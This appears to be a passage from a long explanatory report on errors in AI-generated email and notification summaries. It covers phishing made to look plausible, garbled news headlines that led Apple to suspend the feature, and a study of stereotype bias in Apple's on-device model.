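Crikey claimed in a headline that Apple's feature made scams "look more legit" by rewording them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about priority labels, because Crikey prints Steve's notification but not the email behind it. The notification isn't very polished, and Steve recognised the scam. The model may have copied the odd capitals and the clumsy "pending preparation for Lodgement" from the scammer. The notification also still included a useful clue, a tax return for a two-month period, when Australians normally file an income tax return once a year.

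Still, a summary could make a scam more convincing. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a real phishing email from a sender named "Facebook" whose address was a jumble of letters and digits. The email greeted the recipient by email address instead of by name, warned in poor English that someone had tried to log into the account, and offered two buttons, "Report the user" and "Yes me".

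A model might summarise this email as "Login attempt on your Facebook account; confirm or report." (This summary is an invented example.) The summary accurately reflects what the email claims, but it presents the claim as fact and in better English than the scammer used.

The table compares what a reader could learn from the inbox before and after Apple introduced summaries.

| Warning sign | Old preview | Summary |
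|---|---|---|
| Address doesn't match the sender's name | Not visible, because the inbox shows only the name | Not visible |
| Suspicious links | Not visible until the reader opens the email | Not visible until the reader opens the email |
| Impersonal greeting | Usually visible, because it comes first | Gone |
| Poor spelling and grammar | Visible if it starts early | Usually gone |
| Pushy tone | Visible if it starts early | Softened, though the demand often remains |

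Summaries remove the scammer's own writing, which the old preview showed. Both hide the sender's address and the links. Losing the original wording may matter less as scams improve. Edward Tian, who runs the AI-detection company GPTZero, told Cybernews that scammers' use of AI had left fewer errors in phishing emails, which made information about the sender more important than ever.

Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries could make genuine and fake messages look the same. People would then have to read the messages in full, so the feature would create more work. He also expected people to trust the summaries because of the hype around AI.

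A summary could instead make a scam easier to spot. *Email Summarization to Assist Users in Phishing Identification* (2022) proposed showing people a summary along with labels for manipulative phrases and suspicious requests. The researchers labelled 500 emails by hand and trained the language model T5 to pick out sentences with malicious intent. Such phrases were much denser in the summaries than in the full emails, possibly because shortening removes the filler around them. The researchers had not yet tested whether the labelled summaries helped people avoid scams.

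That design shows a warning with the condensed threat. Apple's might instead show "Account suspended unless payment details updated" under the heading "Priority", which makes it look like a task for today.

Language models can often identify these signs when prompted. In the study of the fake Facebook email, every model flagged something suspicious. Llama 3.1 identified the mismatched address, and Gemma 2 identified the impersonal greeting, the urgency and the bad grammar. This is one example, and Apple's smaller model might do worse. But it suggests that a summariser may omit warning signs, even if it could detect them, because its task is to condense the email.

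Attributing claims to the email might help a little. "Email claims someone tried to log into your Facebook account" is safer than stating the login attempt as fact. "Facebook reports a login attempt" would be worse, because it implies that the email really came from Facebook. But if the summary of every genuine bank email also used "claims", readers would soon stop noticing the word.

### Wrong payments, times and decisions

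Summaries of honest emails can also misstate the facts. One Foot Tsunami shows an example in which Apple Intelligence summarised an email about a new balance owed on a medical bill as a new balance with New Balance, a shoe company that had nothing to do with the bill.

The same blog describes an Apple Intelligence summary that reported a $4.27 book from Amazon as a $427 order. The error led Gruber (2025) to complain that users can't teach Apple Intelligence anything. A child needs to be told only once that small raised digits on a price sign are cents, but an iPhone owner has nowhere to enter that correction, so the next Amazon email with a price in that format will probably produce the same error.

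Mistakes about who paid whom are harder to notice, because "Sam paid you $40" and "You paid Sam $40" contain the same names and amount. *Beta for Apple Intelligence in Apple Mail* quotes a tester, Ezekiel Elin, who wrote in September 2024 that the summaries kept "flipping the direction of payments" in receipts from Venmo, an American payment app. Ackerman, on the blog of the email company Inbox Monster, showed an Apple summary that left it unclear whether an order had gone through or been cancelled.

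The most detailed report of a wrong time is about Gmail. In emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes*, Andrew Bonar describes a card above his flight booking that showed a departure time of 1:15 PM in red, with 3:20 PM struck through. The arrival time was 2:40 PM, with 6:40 PM struck through. Airlines use this format to announce changes, so Bonar checked the weather for a cause and looked into compensation.

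His flight hadn't changed. The struck-through times belonged to his return flight, which was in the same email. The card had combined the two flights and shown them as one flight with a new schedule.

It also gave the flight time as 25 minutes. The four times fit a flight of nearly two and a half hours between time zones one hour apart. The software may have adjusted for that hour in the wrong direction, which would give exactly 25 minutes for the outward flight.

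Bonar blames Gemini, Google's language model, but he doesn't give Google's explanation. Gmail extracted travel details from booking emails long before Gemini existed, so older software may have caused the error. Either way, a passenger who believed the card could have rearranged a whole day around a change that never happened.

The clearest example of a reader missing a decision comes from a group chat. Matthew Cassinelli, also quoted in *Beta for Apple Intelligence in Apple Mail*, read summaries and skimmed the messages while his friends planned a barbecue and a film. Afterwards, he didn't know that the barbecue wasn't at his house or which film they had chosen. Long email threads carry the same risk, because a late reply can overturn an earlier agreement.

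Google has since connected its summaries to reminders. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* explains that Gmail can suggest a reminder when a thread mentions a task with a due date. The reminder appears at the top of the inbox on that day. If the model picks the wrong date from a thread that mentions several, the user could get the reminder after the real deadline. Users can edit the date, but they would have to notice the mistake first.

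These cases don't show how often the summaries are wrong, and neither company publishes an error rate in its guides to these features. Apple's graders rated 7.2% of email summaries poor in 2024, which is still the most useful figure, although it doesn't cover Gmail or Apple's newer models. Complaints continued after Apple replaced the model. In *Is there a way to turn off the AI summary* (2025), a Mac owner running macOS 26.1 wrote that Mail's summaries were wrong but gave no examples.

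### Responses and possible fixes

Apple didn't answer Crikey's questions. That week, it told the BBC that it would make clearer when text was an Apple Intelligence summary. This would help readers recognize a summary, but not judge whether the email is genuine.

Google warns on its help page that Gemini "may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information" and provides a "Bad suggestion" button under each summary. Apple's Mail app also accepts feedback. These reports may improve later versions, but readers can only report errors they notice. Gmail users can remove the summaries by turning off "smart features", but this also disables other tools, such as proofreading.

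Android Authority suggested a more direct fix for scams. Apple Mail can already identify the verified addresses of some companies, so it could check the sender before calling an email urgent. Such checks aren't foolproof. *Phishing scam exploits Apple Mail 'trusted sender' label* (Knutsson, March 2026) describes a suspicious email that Apple Mail displayed under the banner "This message was sent from a trusted sender."

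For bookings, Bonar wants mail apps to copy times from the email, link each one to where it appears there, and show a schedule change only when the sender announces one. These rules would have prevented the error on his card and would also suit bills and receipts.

Mail apps could be stricter still with emails that ask for money or login details. If the app can't verify the sender, it could show the email's opening lines instead of a summary and leave off the priority label. Some genuine companies would fail the check, but their customers would lose very little, because they'd see the same preview that Mail showed everyone before 2024.

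## False news alerts and Apple's pause

Unlike most of the text messages and emails behind bad summaries, news alerts are public, so readers can often see exactly which words a summary dropped or changed. The best-known errors occurred over two months, between November 2024 and January 2025, when Apple's summariser condensed alerts from several large publishers into false headlines.

### From "arrest warrant" to "arrested"

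On 21 November 2024, an iPhone combined three alerts from the New York Times app into "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration." The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, but nobody had arrested him. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative news site ProPublica, posted a screenshot of the summary on the social network Bluesky. The BBC reported on the screenshot the following month but couldn't verify it independently, and the New York Times declined to comment.

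The BBC describes the underlying story without quoting the alert. A typical headline for it would be "International Criminal Court issues arrest warrant for Netanyahu", which has eight words. Removing them a few at a time shows where the meaning changes:

1. Without "International Criminal Court issues", the headline becomes "Arrest warrant for Netanyahu". The reader no longer learns who wants him arrested, but the headline is still true.
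2. Without "warrant", the arrest is no longer something that a court has asked for. The word "for" has nothing to connect to either, so it goes too.
3. This leaves "arrest" and "Netanyahu". To make a clause out of them, the model needs a verb, and "arrest" becomes "arrested".

In the headline, "arrest" describes a kind of warrant, but the summary reports that an arrest took place. A model doesn't really delete words in stages, but the summary clearly needed the word "warrant". "Arrest warrant for Netanyahu" is only two words longer than "Netanyahu arrested", and no longer than the clause about Smollett.

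### "Luigi Mangione shoots himself"

In December 2024, Luigi Mangione was fighting extradition to New York, where prosecutors had charged him with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The BBC reported on its live page that he shouted that something was "completely unjust" on his way into a court in Pennsylvania. The BBC News app sent an alert that began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and also mentioned the extradition. Apple's summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" and continued with two accurate clauses about Syria and South Korea.

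T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* also gives the "angry outburst" headline as the source of the error. The wording matches a screenshot of the original alert in the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, so there is little doubt about what text the model was given.

Nothing in the alert suggests that Mangione had hurt himself. The error probably came from the phrase "CEO shooting suspect", which means "the suspect in the shooting of a chief executive". People who follow the news understand it easily, but a model could treat "shooting" as something happening now and Mangione, the only person the alert names, as both the shooter and the person shot. This would explain "himself", although only Apple could check.

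The summary also dropped "suspect". A summary reading "Luigi Mangione shoots CEO" would have matched the charge against him but presented his guilt as fact, and far fewer readers would have noticed anything wrong. Journalists make this mistake too. In *Apple's AI Is Constantly Butchering Huge News Stories Sent to Millions*, Tangermann called Mangione "the man who killed" Thompson when no court had convicted him.

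### A champion before the final

On 2 January 2025, Luke Littler won his semi-final at the PDC World Championship, a darts tournament. The next day, hours before the final, Apple's summary of BBC News alerts began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". If the original alert was something like "Littler wins PDC World Championship semi-final", omitting the last word would have been enough to cause the error.

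Prolific North's *NUJ backs BBC over Apple Intelligence ‘fake news’ summaries* reports that Littler went on to win the title that evening. The summary still misreported the BBC's story, which was about the semi-final, and could have led a fan who saw it on Friday afternoon to think the final was already over.

Some users of the separate BBC Sport app got a summary that day that began correctly with "Luke Littler faces Michael van Gerwen in PDC World Championship final" but continued with "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay." Nadal is Spanish and had made no such announcement. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the Nadal claim seemed to come from a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, and the effect of his openness on tennis.

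This error is a misattribution rather than a lost qualifier. The model kept "Brazilian" from the real story and applied it to a much more famous player. If the alert described Reis da Silva without naming him, the model may have supplied a name it had often seen near the words "tennis player". Checking the summary's names against the alerts would have caught the error, unless another alert in the stack mentioned Nadal.

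### Headlines have few words to spare

More examples followed within days. Sky News (2025) published several original headlines alongside Apple's versions. The table lists these pairs, with the longer headlines shortened, and adds the Mangione alert.

| Publisher's headline | Apple's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| BBC: "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | A description of the suspect became something he did |
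| Sky News: Jess Phillips says "there could be a new national inquiry" into grooming gangs "if victims ask for one" | Phillips calls for a new inquiry (Sky's description, not the exact words) | "Could" and "if" disappeared |
| Sky News: "Gisele Pelicot says she went to court" for her children and grandchildren "after convictions in mass rape trial" | Pelicot "defended her convictions" | Other people's convictions became hers |
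| The Telegraph: "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | The supermarket's support became Starmer's |

All seven words of the Starmer summary appear in the headline, in the same order. The model left out "Blow to" and "as supermarket giant", so the summary wrongly described the prime minister as supporting the people who opposed his tax. A program that checked only for new words or names would not have detected the error.

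The Pelicot summary can be read in two ways, and both are wrong. Gisèle Pelicot's ex-husband had drugged her, raped her and invited other men to rape her, and the headline referred to the rapists' convictions. "Defended her convictions" could mean that she had stood up for her beliefs, which the headline didn't report, or that a court had convicted her, though she was the victim.

Phillips, a British minister, had said only that an inquiry was possible if victims wanted one. Elon Musk was attacking her and Starmer at the time for not holding a national inquiry, so the summary made it look as if she had given in.

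A summary can also be true and still miss the news. Sky reported that a prison officer had received a 15-month sentence after being filmed having sex with a prisoner. Apple's summary, "prison officer filmed having sex with inmate", omitted the sentence, which was the reason for the alert. Someone who had followed the case might have thought that a second film had come out.

Sometimes a summary omits only part of a word. The blog Pixel Envy noted one that said a "vaccine lawyer" was helping to pick health officials, when the story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer.

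A summariser can safely cut greetings, repetition and small talk from an email, but a headline usually has no such padding. It mostly states who did what, with a few words that show how certain or complete it is, such as "suspect", "warrant", "could" or "semi-final". A program that shortens text may drop these words as minor details, but the headline is often false without them.

The four complete summaries that the BBC printed have 11 to 20 words each and cover 11 stories in total, an average of six words per story. The full headlines behind the table have 12 to 20 words, so the model has to drop half to two-thirds of what the editor thought necessary. All four summaries would have fit the 20-word limit in some of Apple's leaked prompts, although this doesn't prove that Apple used one of those prompts for news.

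The errors often describe events that haven't happened yet, and a shortage of words doesn't explain why. The technology columnist Fowler (2025) reported in *The Washington Post* that a 15 January summary of the newspaper's alerts falsely stated that Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio had been confirmed to posts in Donald Trump's cabinet. The summary also stated that Pete Hegseth, another nominee, had lost his job. The Senate was holding confirmation hearings that week, and "confirmation hearing" can shrink to "confirmed" much as "arrest warrant" shrank to "arrested". Warrants often lead to arrests, and hearings to confirmations, so the model may tend to write the expected outcome before it happens.

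### Under the publisher's name

The phone showed these summaries as notifications from the BBC, Sky News or the New York Times, with the publisher's logo beside them. Apple's small icon was the only sign that the publisher had not written the words. The BBC wrote that such a summary "appears to be directly from the BBC" when it is Apple's version of much longer headlines.

Publishers couldn't correct the false summaries themselves, because their own text was right and the false version existed only on readers' phones. The BBC thought most people's summaries were probably unique, because each phone combined whichever alerts its owner had received. A publisher therefore couldn't know who had seen a false headline, or what it was, unless a reader sent in a screenshot. Apple hadn't disclosed how many reports it had received from users.

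Tangermann quotes Fowler's complaint that publishers "have no power over what iOS does" to their alerts. The marketing company that asked Apple how to opt its emails out of summaries had the same problem, though much less was at stake.

Willison concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. Nobody could review a different summary for every phone before it appeared. Publishers could instead write a very short version of each alert, which the phone could list without using a language model. An editor would need to approve a version such as "Arrest warrant for Netanyahu" only once. This would mean extra work for newsrooms, and Apple would have to provide a place for the short text. But the publisher would be responsible for every word under its logo.

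### The complaints and Apple's first answer

Apple Intelligence became available in British English on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. That week, the BBC contacted Apple about the Mangione summary "to raise this concern and fix the problem", but Apple declined to comment.

On 18 December, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group known by its French initials RSF, urged Apple to remove the feature, according to CNN's *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports* (2024). RSF argued that generative AI was "too immature to produce reliable information for the public" and shouldn't be on the market "for such uses". 9to5Mac found this vague and thought it might be a call to outlaw anything from notification summaries to all generative AI. The words "for such uses" suggest something narrower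 than a general ban, but they could still cover many products besides Apple's.

Apple didn't answer the BBC until 6 January, three days after the Littler and Nadal summaries. The company said that its AI features were in beta and that it was "continuously making improvements" with the help of user feedback. It promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would "further clarify" when Apple Intelligence had written the text on the screen, and asked users to report unexpected summaries.

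The only specific change Apple announced in this statement was a clearer label. The BBC, which had complained about accuracy, replied that some of the summaries "completely contradict" its journalism. Vincent Berthier, head of RSF's technology desk, said that the label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check the news for themselves. Britain's National Union of Journalists called on Apple to remove the feature. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, called the technology "out of control" and accused Apple of using the news as a "test product".

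The feature's general release weakened Apple's defence that it was in beta. By January, the feature was in the regular version of iOS, not just in test versions used by volunteers, and Apple was using Apple Intelligence to market new iPhones.

Apple still seemed to be relying on the labelling plan in mid-January. When Sky News asked for comment for its 14 January report, Apple sent a link to a BBC article about the planned change.

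### What iOS 18.3 changed

Two days later, on 16 January, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. Fowler called this a "rare admission of product failure". He had complained about the *Washington Post* alerts only the day before, so Apple was probably already preparing the change. The New York Times' *Apple Plans to Disable A.I. Features Summarizing News Notifications* (2025) attributed the decision to an outcry from British media.

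MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) lists four changes:

- Apple switched off summaries for the whole News & Entertainment category until a later update.
- The phone put all remaining summaries in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications.
- In Settings, anyone turning summaries on saw a warning that the feature was in beta and could make errors.
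- Users could control summaries for a particular app directly from the lock screen.

The suspension took effect for the public only when Apple released the final version later that month. Until then, phones running iOS 18.2 could still summarise the news.

Apple kept summaries for personal messages and emails after the update. These summaries got the italics and the warning, but Apple announced no change to how the model handled jokes, breakups or family group chats. Message summaries had done worst in Apple's own tests, so they would have been the obvious ones to suspend if accuracy had been the only criterion.

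It was still reasonable to treat news differently, because a false headline can mislead many people about a public event. But publishers also had press offices, a trade union and a large audience for their complaints. Ordinary users have no comparable way to put pressure on Apple, even when a summary misreports a mother's text to her son about a hike as a suicide attempt.

Apple also defined the suspension by type of app, so a news headline in an email newsletter or a friend's message could still end up in a summary.

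The BBC welcomed the suspension and said it looked forward to working with Apple on the next steps. RSF said that Apple shouldn't bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. In the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that firms had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model would never make things up. If he is right, RSF's condition rules out automatic news summaries. That is defensible for headlines, which readers can take in at a glance, but it is much stricter than requiring Apple to fix the known errors.

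### The return in iOS 26

Apple brought news summaries back on 22 July 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple says it has improved the summaries and addressed problems that could cause confusion with headlines. The article gives no error rate from before or after the changes.

After installing the beta, users chose which categories of apps to summarise. Under News & Entertainment, they saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that the other two categories had no such warning. Summaries of personal messages therefore had none, although changed meanings were their main fault too.

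The setup screen also had a more general disclaimer that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning of the original notification", according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. This is much franker than Apple's promise a few months earlier to "further clarify" who had written the text. But users see it during setup, perhaps months before they see a false headline. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* reports no other explicit warnings after that screen.

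On the lock screen, news summaries appear in italics with the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". They look different from other apps' summaries, as 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows. The label addresses the publishers' complaint that Apple's words looked like theirs, but the publisher's name still appears, and the label doesn't warn readers that the summary may be wrong.

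According to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, the BBC had asked Apple not to bring the summaries back. The article also describes one of the first odd results from the beta, in which the phone condensed five items from Apple's News app into "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence." heise online considers each part true, but together they make little sense. Osbourne had died on the day Apple released the beta, so the second item was probably a tribute. If so, the summary kept the topic but left out the news, as the summary about the prison officer had.

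heise online blames the lack of source text, since the model has to make an already short notification even shorter. It suggests that the model could do better if it could get more details from the news app or open the link to the article, but adds that this would be hard to combine with Apple's focus on privacy. More text might have supplied the name of the Brazilian tennis player. It would have done less for the Starmer summary, because that headline already made clear who was backing the farmers.

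The Osbourne summary is confusing but harmless, and the return of news summaries doesn't seem to have caused another dispute as large as the one over Mangione. Apple may have made the model more accurate, fewer people may have turned the summaries on after reading the red warning, or the press may have lost interest in garbled headlines.

Apple still offers notification summaries in iOS 27, but its June 2026 announcement of new models included no test results for the summaries. Publishers therefore still have no public figure for how often they change a headline's meaning.

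## An independent test of how Apple's model fills gaps

Apple hasn't published accuracy figures for its newer summaries, but outside researchers have been able to run its on-device model since 2025. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026), a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, examines how the model handles ambiguous texts. In one example, a text mentions two clients, one of whom has tested positive, without identifying which. The model's summary attributed the positive result to the client described as gay.

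### Which version of the model

Apple (2025) opened the on-device model to app developers through its Foundation Models framework. According to AppleInsider, AI Forensics built its own app on this framework and used the app to summarise test texts.

AppleInsider nevertheless called the results "notification summaries created by Apple's AI feature". The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* also treats them as the summaries people see on their lock screens. But Apple's notification summariser is the base model plus an adapter that developers don't get. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), a separate audit through the same framework, explains that the framework gives access only to the general base model. AI Forensics therefore almost certainly tested the base model, not the version that summarises notifications.

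The adapter could make the shipped feature better or worse than the study suggests. Apple's entailment check on the adapter's training data should have rejected summaries that name one client when the text could mean either, unless the checking model shared the bias. The bias could well carry over to notification summaries, since the tested version and the shipped one share a base model, but the study's percentages don't apply directly to those summaries.

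The results apply more directly to other companies' apps. The journaling app Gratitude, which Apple promoted in September 2025 as an app that uses the framework, writes weekly summaries of people's challenges and successes. According to The Decoder, summarising is one of the tasks Apple recommends the developer model for.

### Whose ethnicity gets mentioned

In the first experiment, AI Forensics used 200 fictitious news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity. Each story had four versions, with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist, and the model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The model mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the protagonist was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. In one pair, the summary kept the word "Hispanic" for a Hispanic man but dropped "white" from an otherwise identical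 story.

Since all four groups appeared in the same stories, differences in subject matter can't explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that the model learned from text in which writers rarely mention that someone is white, so it treats "white" as unimportant.

The experiment measured how often a summary repeated an ethnicity that the story had already stated. It didn't test whether the model assumes most people are white, which is how AppleInsider interprets the 53%.

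Any one of these summaries could be faithful, because leaving out a person's ethnicity often doesn't change the story. The bias shows up only over many summaries. Suppose someone gets 100 shoplifting alerts that all state the suspect's ethnicity, half of them white and half Asian. At the study's rates, about 27 summaries would mention that the suspect was white and about 45 that the suspect was Asian. The reader could conclude that Asian suspects were more common.

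AI Forensics also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. The summaries kept women's first names in 80% of cases and men's in 69%, and referred to men by surname alone more often. The Decoder notes that research links surname-only references to higher perceived status. This result is harder to interpret than the one about ethnicity. If the men in the headlines were better known than the women, that could explain some of the difference, because famous people can be identified by surname alone.

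### The surgeon, the nurse and the word "she"

The largest experiment used short scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. An invented example is a text from a friend who works in a hospital: "The surgeon argued with the nurse because she was late for the operation."

Either person could have been late. To shorten the message, a model might keep only the lateness, but "She was late for the operation" doesn't identify anyone once the surgeon and the nurse are gone. The model then has to replace "she" with a noun, and the message doesn't settle which. The possible summaries include:

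- "Nurse late for operation." This follows the stereotype that nurses are women and surgeons are men.
- "Surgeon late for operation." This goes against the stereotype, but the message doesn't support it either.
- "Surgeon and nurse argued about lateness." This is faithful, because it leaves the question open.

The faithful version has only six words, so it fits within Apple's ten-word limit. But it seems vague beside the other two, and a model that prioritizes the most useful fact will tend to identify who was late.

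The recipient may know that the surgeon is a woman and the nurse is a man, which makes the original message clear to them. The summary "Nurse late for operation" would blame the wrong person and remove the word "she", which would have told the recipient who was late. In the group chats described earlier, the messages showed who had done what, but here the fact that identifies the late person may exist only in the recipient's memory.

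AI Forensics tested 70,000 such scenarios and found that 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one profession. Of those, 67% followed gender stereotypes. So about 52% of all the summaries followed a stereotype, 25% went against it and 23% didn't tie the pronoun to one profession.

A model that chose at random would match the stereotype half the time, so the evidence of bias is the difference between 50% and 67%. An unbiased model that still chose in 77% of cases would make just as many unsupported claims, but only about half of them would match the stereotype.

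According to The Decoder, the model's choices closely tracked the share of women in each profession in the United States. Guessing this way might often be right, since most nurses are women. But the mistakes would mainly affect people in jobs unusual for their gender, such as female surgeons and male nurses.

### 70,000 scenarios or 10,000 summaries

AI Forensics reports 70,000 summaries for the pronoun experiment alone, while The Decoder and AppleInsider put the whole study at more than 10,000. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, also gives "over 10,000 outputs". These figures don't strictly conflict, but "more than 10,000" would be an unusual way to describe a study of nearly 80,000 summaries.

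The smaller figure may leave out the pronoun experiment. The ethnicity experiment produced 8,000 summaries, and the one on social stereotypes had 900 scenarios. If the model also summarised each BBC headline ten times, the total without the pronoun experiment would be 10,900. AI Forensics may instead have generated 70,000 scenarios and summarised only some of them, but both explanations are guesses.

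The variety of the sentences matters more than the number of scenarios. Writing 70,000 scenarios by hand would be impractical, so the researchers probably inserted professions into templates. For example, 60 professions make 3,540 ordered pairs, and combining those with two pronouns and ten sentence patterns gives 70,800 scenarios. If the actual test was built similarly, it covered many jobs but few ways of writing about them, and different sentence patterns could have produced a rate well above or below 77%.

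### Invented links between people and prejudices

Another 900 scenarios covered eight other social characteristics, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Each was ambiguous in much the same way as the text about the two clients. One scenario involved two panelists, one of whom was unfamiliar with the topic, and the model's summary identified that person as the panelist of short stature. Other summaries linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant job applicant as unfit for work.

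The model made an unsupported association in 15% of these scenarios, and 72% of those associations matched a stereotype. It left these questions open far more often than the ones about pronouns. One possible reason is that writers constantly have to work out whom "she" refers to, so the model's training data contains many examples of this, whereas "one of the clients" can stay as it is.

These errors are less common than the pronoun errors but can do more damage. If a colleague's message says that one of two clients has tested positive, a summary that names the wrong client reports a false medical result for that person.

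### A smaller model that guessed less

AI Forensics ran the same scenarios through Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a third as many parameters as Apple's. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Apple's on-device model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 3 billion | about 1 billion |
| Scenarios with an invented association | 15% | 6% |
| Share of those associations that matched a stereotype | 72% | 59% |
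| Stereotyped associations as a share of all scenarios | 10.8% | 3.5% |

The difference between 15% and 6% is too large to be chance. If each model summarised each of the 900 scenarios once, Apple's model invented about 135 associations and Google's Gemma about 54. The difference between 72% and 59% is much less certain because Gemma's figure is based on so few cases. Its 59% is about 32 of the 54, and choosing at random would produce 27 on average.

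The comparison shows that small models don't necessarily invent these links. Two studies of other models support this. *HALF* (2025) scored models on how often their summaries added unsupported demographic details, where lower is better. A three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.259, while the much larger Claude 4 scored above 0.450. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychology experts looked for stereotypes in summaries of people's life stories. They found the fewest stereotypes in summaries by a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and the most gender stereotypes in summaries by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper suggests that more powerful models may also learn subtler biases.

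This doesn't mean that Apple could fix the problem by using a smaller model. Gemma and Apple's model also differ in their training data, in how they were taught to follow instructions, and in how heavily their weights are compressed, and any of these differences could explain the result. Gemma may also have copied more of the source text. A model that repeats "one of the clients" word for word can't name the wrong client, but it doesn't shorten the message much either.

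It also doesn't show that Google's models are less biased in general. Rickman (2025) compared summaries written for care services and found that those by one of Google's Gemma models differed most between men and women. The model played down women's needs more often than men's. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the study's measures.

Pandey and colleagues found that Apple's model did comparatively well when the text contained the answer. They gave it 310 emails, news items and technical texts, none of them written to be ambiguous. Another language model rated 86.2% of its summaries as grounded in the source text, compared with 81.3% for a four-billion-parameter Gemma and lower shares for two other small models. Apple's model refused to summarise 57 of the texts, and the other models refused none. The 86.2% appears to cover only the 253 texts it summarised, since 218 out of 253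 rounds to 86.2% and no whole number out of 310 does.

Apple's model did much worse when a question had no answer. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, it confidently made up an answer 69% of the time, compared with 26% for the same Gemma model. Answering questions is a different task from summarising, and the rival models ran on servers, which may have affected the comparison. Still, both studies suggest that Apple's model is unusually likely to fill in missing information.

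### How often real messages are ambiguous

AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns "the biggest flaw in the research", because real messages may not contain them. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and "not naturalistic notifications". The study used fictitious stories, BBC headlines and constructed scenarios, so the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory is wrong to describe it as a study of personal messages.

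The objection is right that the study doesn't show how often the problem affects ordinary messages. That depends on how many messages contain this kind of ambiguity, which the study doesn't give. If one in 1,000 did, and the model resolved 77% of those, as it did in the study, about one summary in 1,300 would contain an unsupported choice. If one in 20 did, it would be about one in 26.

But the researchers had good reason to write ambiguous texts. If a message states that the nurse was late, a summary that says the same is correct and reveals nothing about bias. A summary can show which person the model tends to choose only if the text doesn't specify who was late.

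Real messages may also be ambiguous to a model more often than to people, because the model may not have the earlier conversation that makes "She's late again" clear. In its objection, AppleInsider probably underestimated how often this happens.

One possible safeguard is to run the model several times and check whether its answers match. Pandey and colleagues generated five answers to each of a set of false-premise questions and withheld the answer when the five differed. This cut confident inventions from 75% to 2.6%. The method takes up to five times as much computing, which uses more time and battery on a phone. It would probably work less well against stereotypes, because the model could make the same mistake all five times, such as blaming the nurse.

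### Apple and the EU AI Act

Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reported a response from Apple. In its 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple said it works "continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". Apple has since replaced the model that AI Forensics tested, and released its 2026 software updates on 14 September. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on the new models.

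AI Forensics also argues that Apple's model falls under the EU AI Act. According to The Decoder, the group says the model is powerful enough to count as "general-purpose AI" and is used by so many people that it might even count as posing a "systemic risk", which would bring stricter duties.

The first claim looks sound. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the threshold for general-purpose models as 10²³ computing operations during training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token. Apple trained its 2024 model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on 6.3 trillion tokens in the main training stage, or about 1.02 × 10²³ operations. That is just over the threshold, even without the later stages or the earlier training of the larger model it came from. Makers of such models must meet transparency requirements and have a copyright policy.

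The claim about systemic risk is weaker. The computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about 100 times as many, so the argument has to rely on the number of users. Even if regulators accepted it, Apple wouldn't necessarily have to do much about stereotypes. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Apple hasn't signed, sets out how companies can comply with the Act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that the code's list of specified systemic risks leaves out fundamental rights. However, developers must also identify other risks that could be systemic, and these might include bias in summaries.

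AI Forensics notes that Apple benefits from a two-year transition period. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Apple gave developers a test version of its 2025 model in June of that year and released the model to the public in September. Whether the model qualifies for the extra time may depend on which release counts and whether regulators see it as a new model or an update of the 2024 one.

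## Summaries on Pixel phones and in WhatsApp

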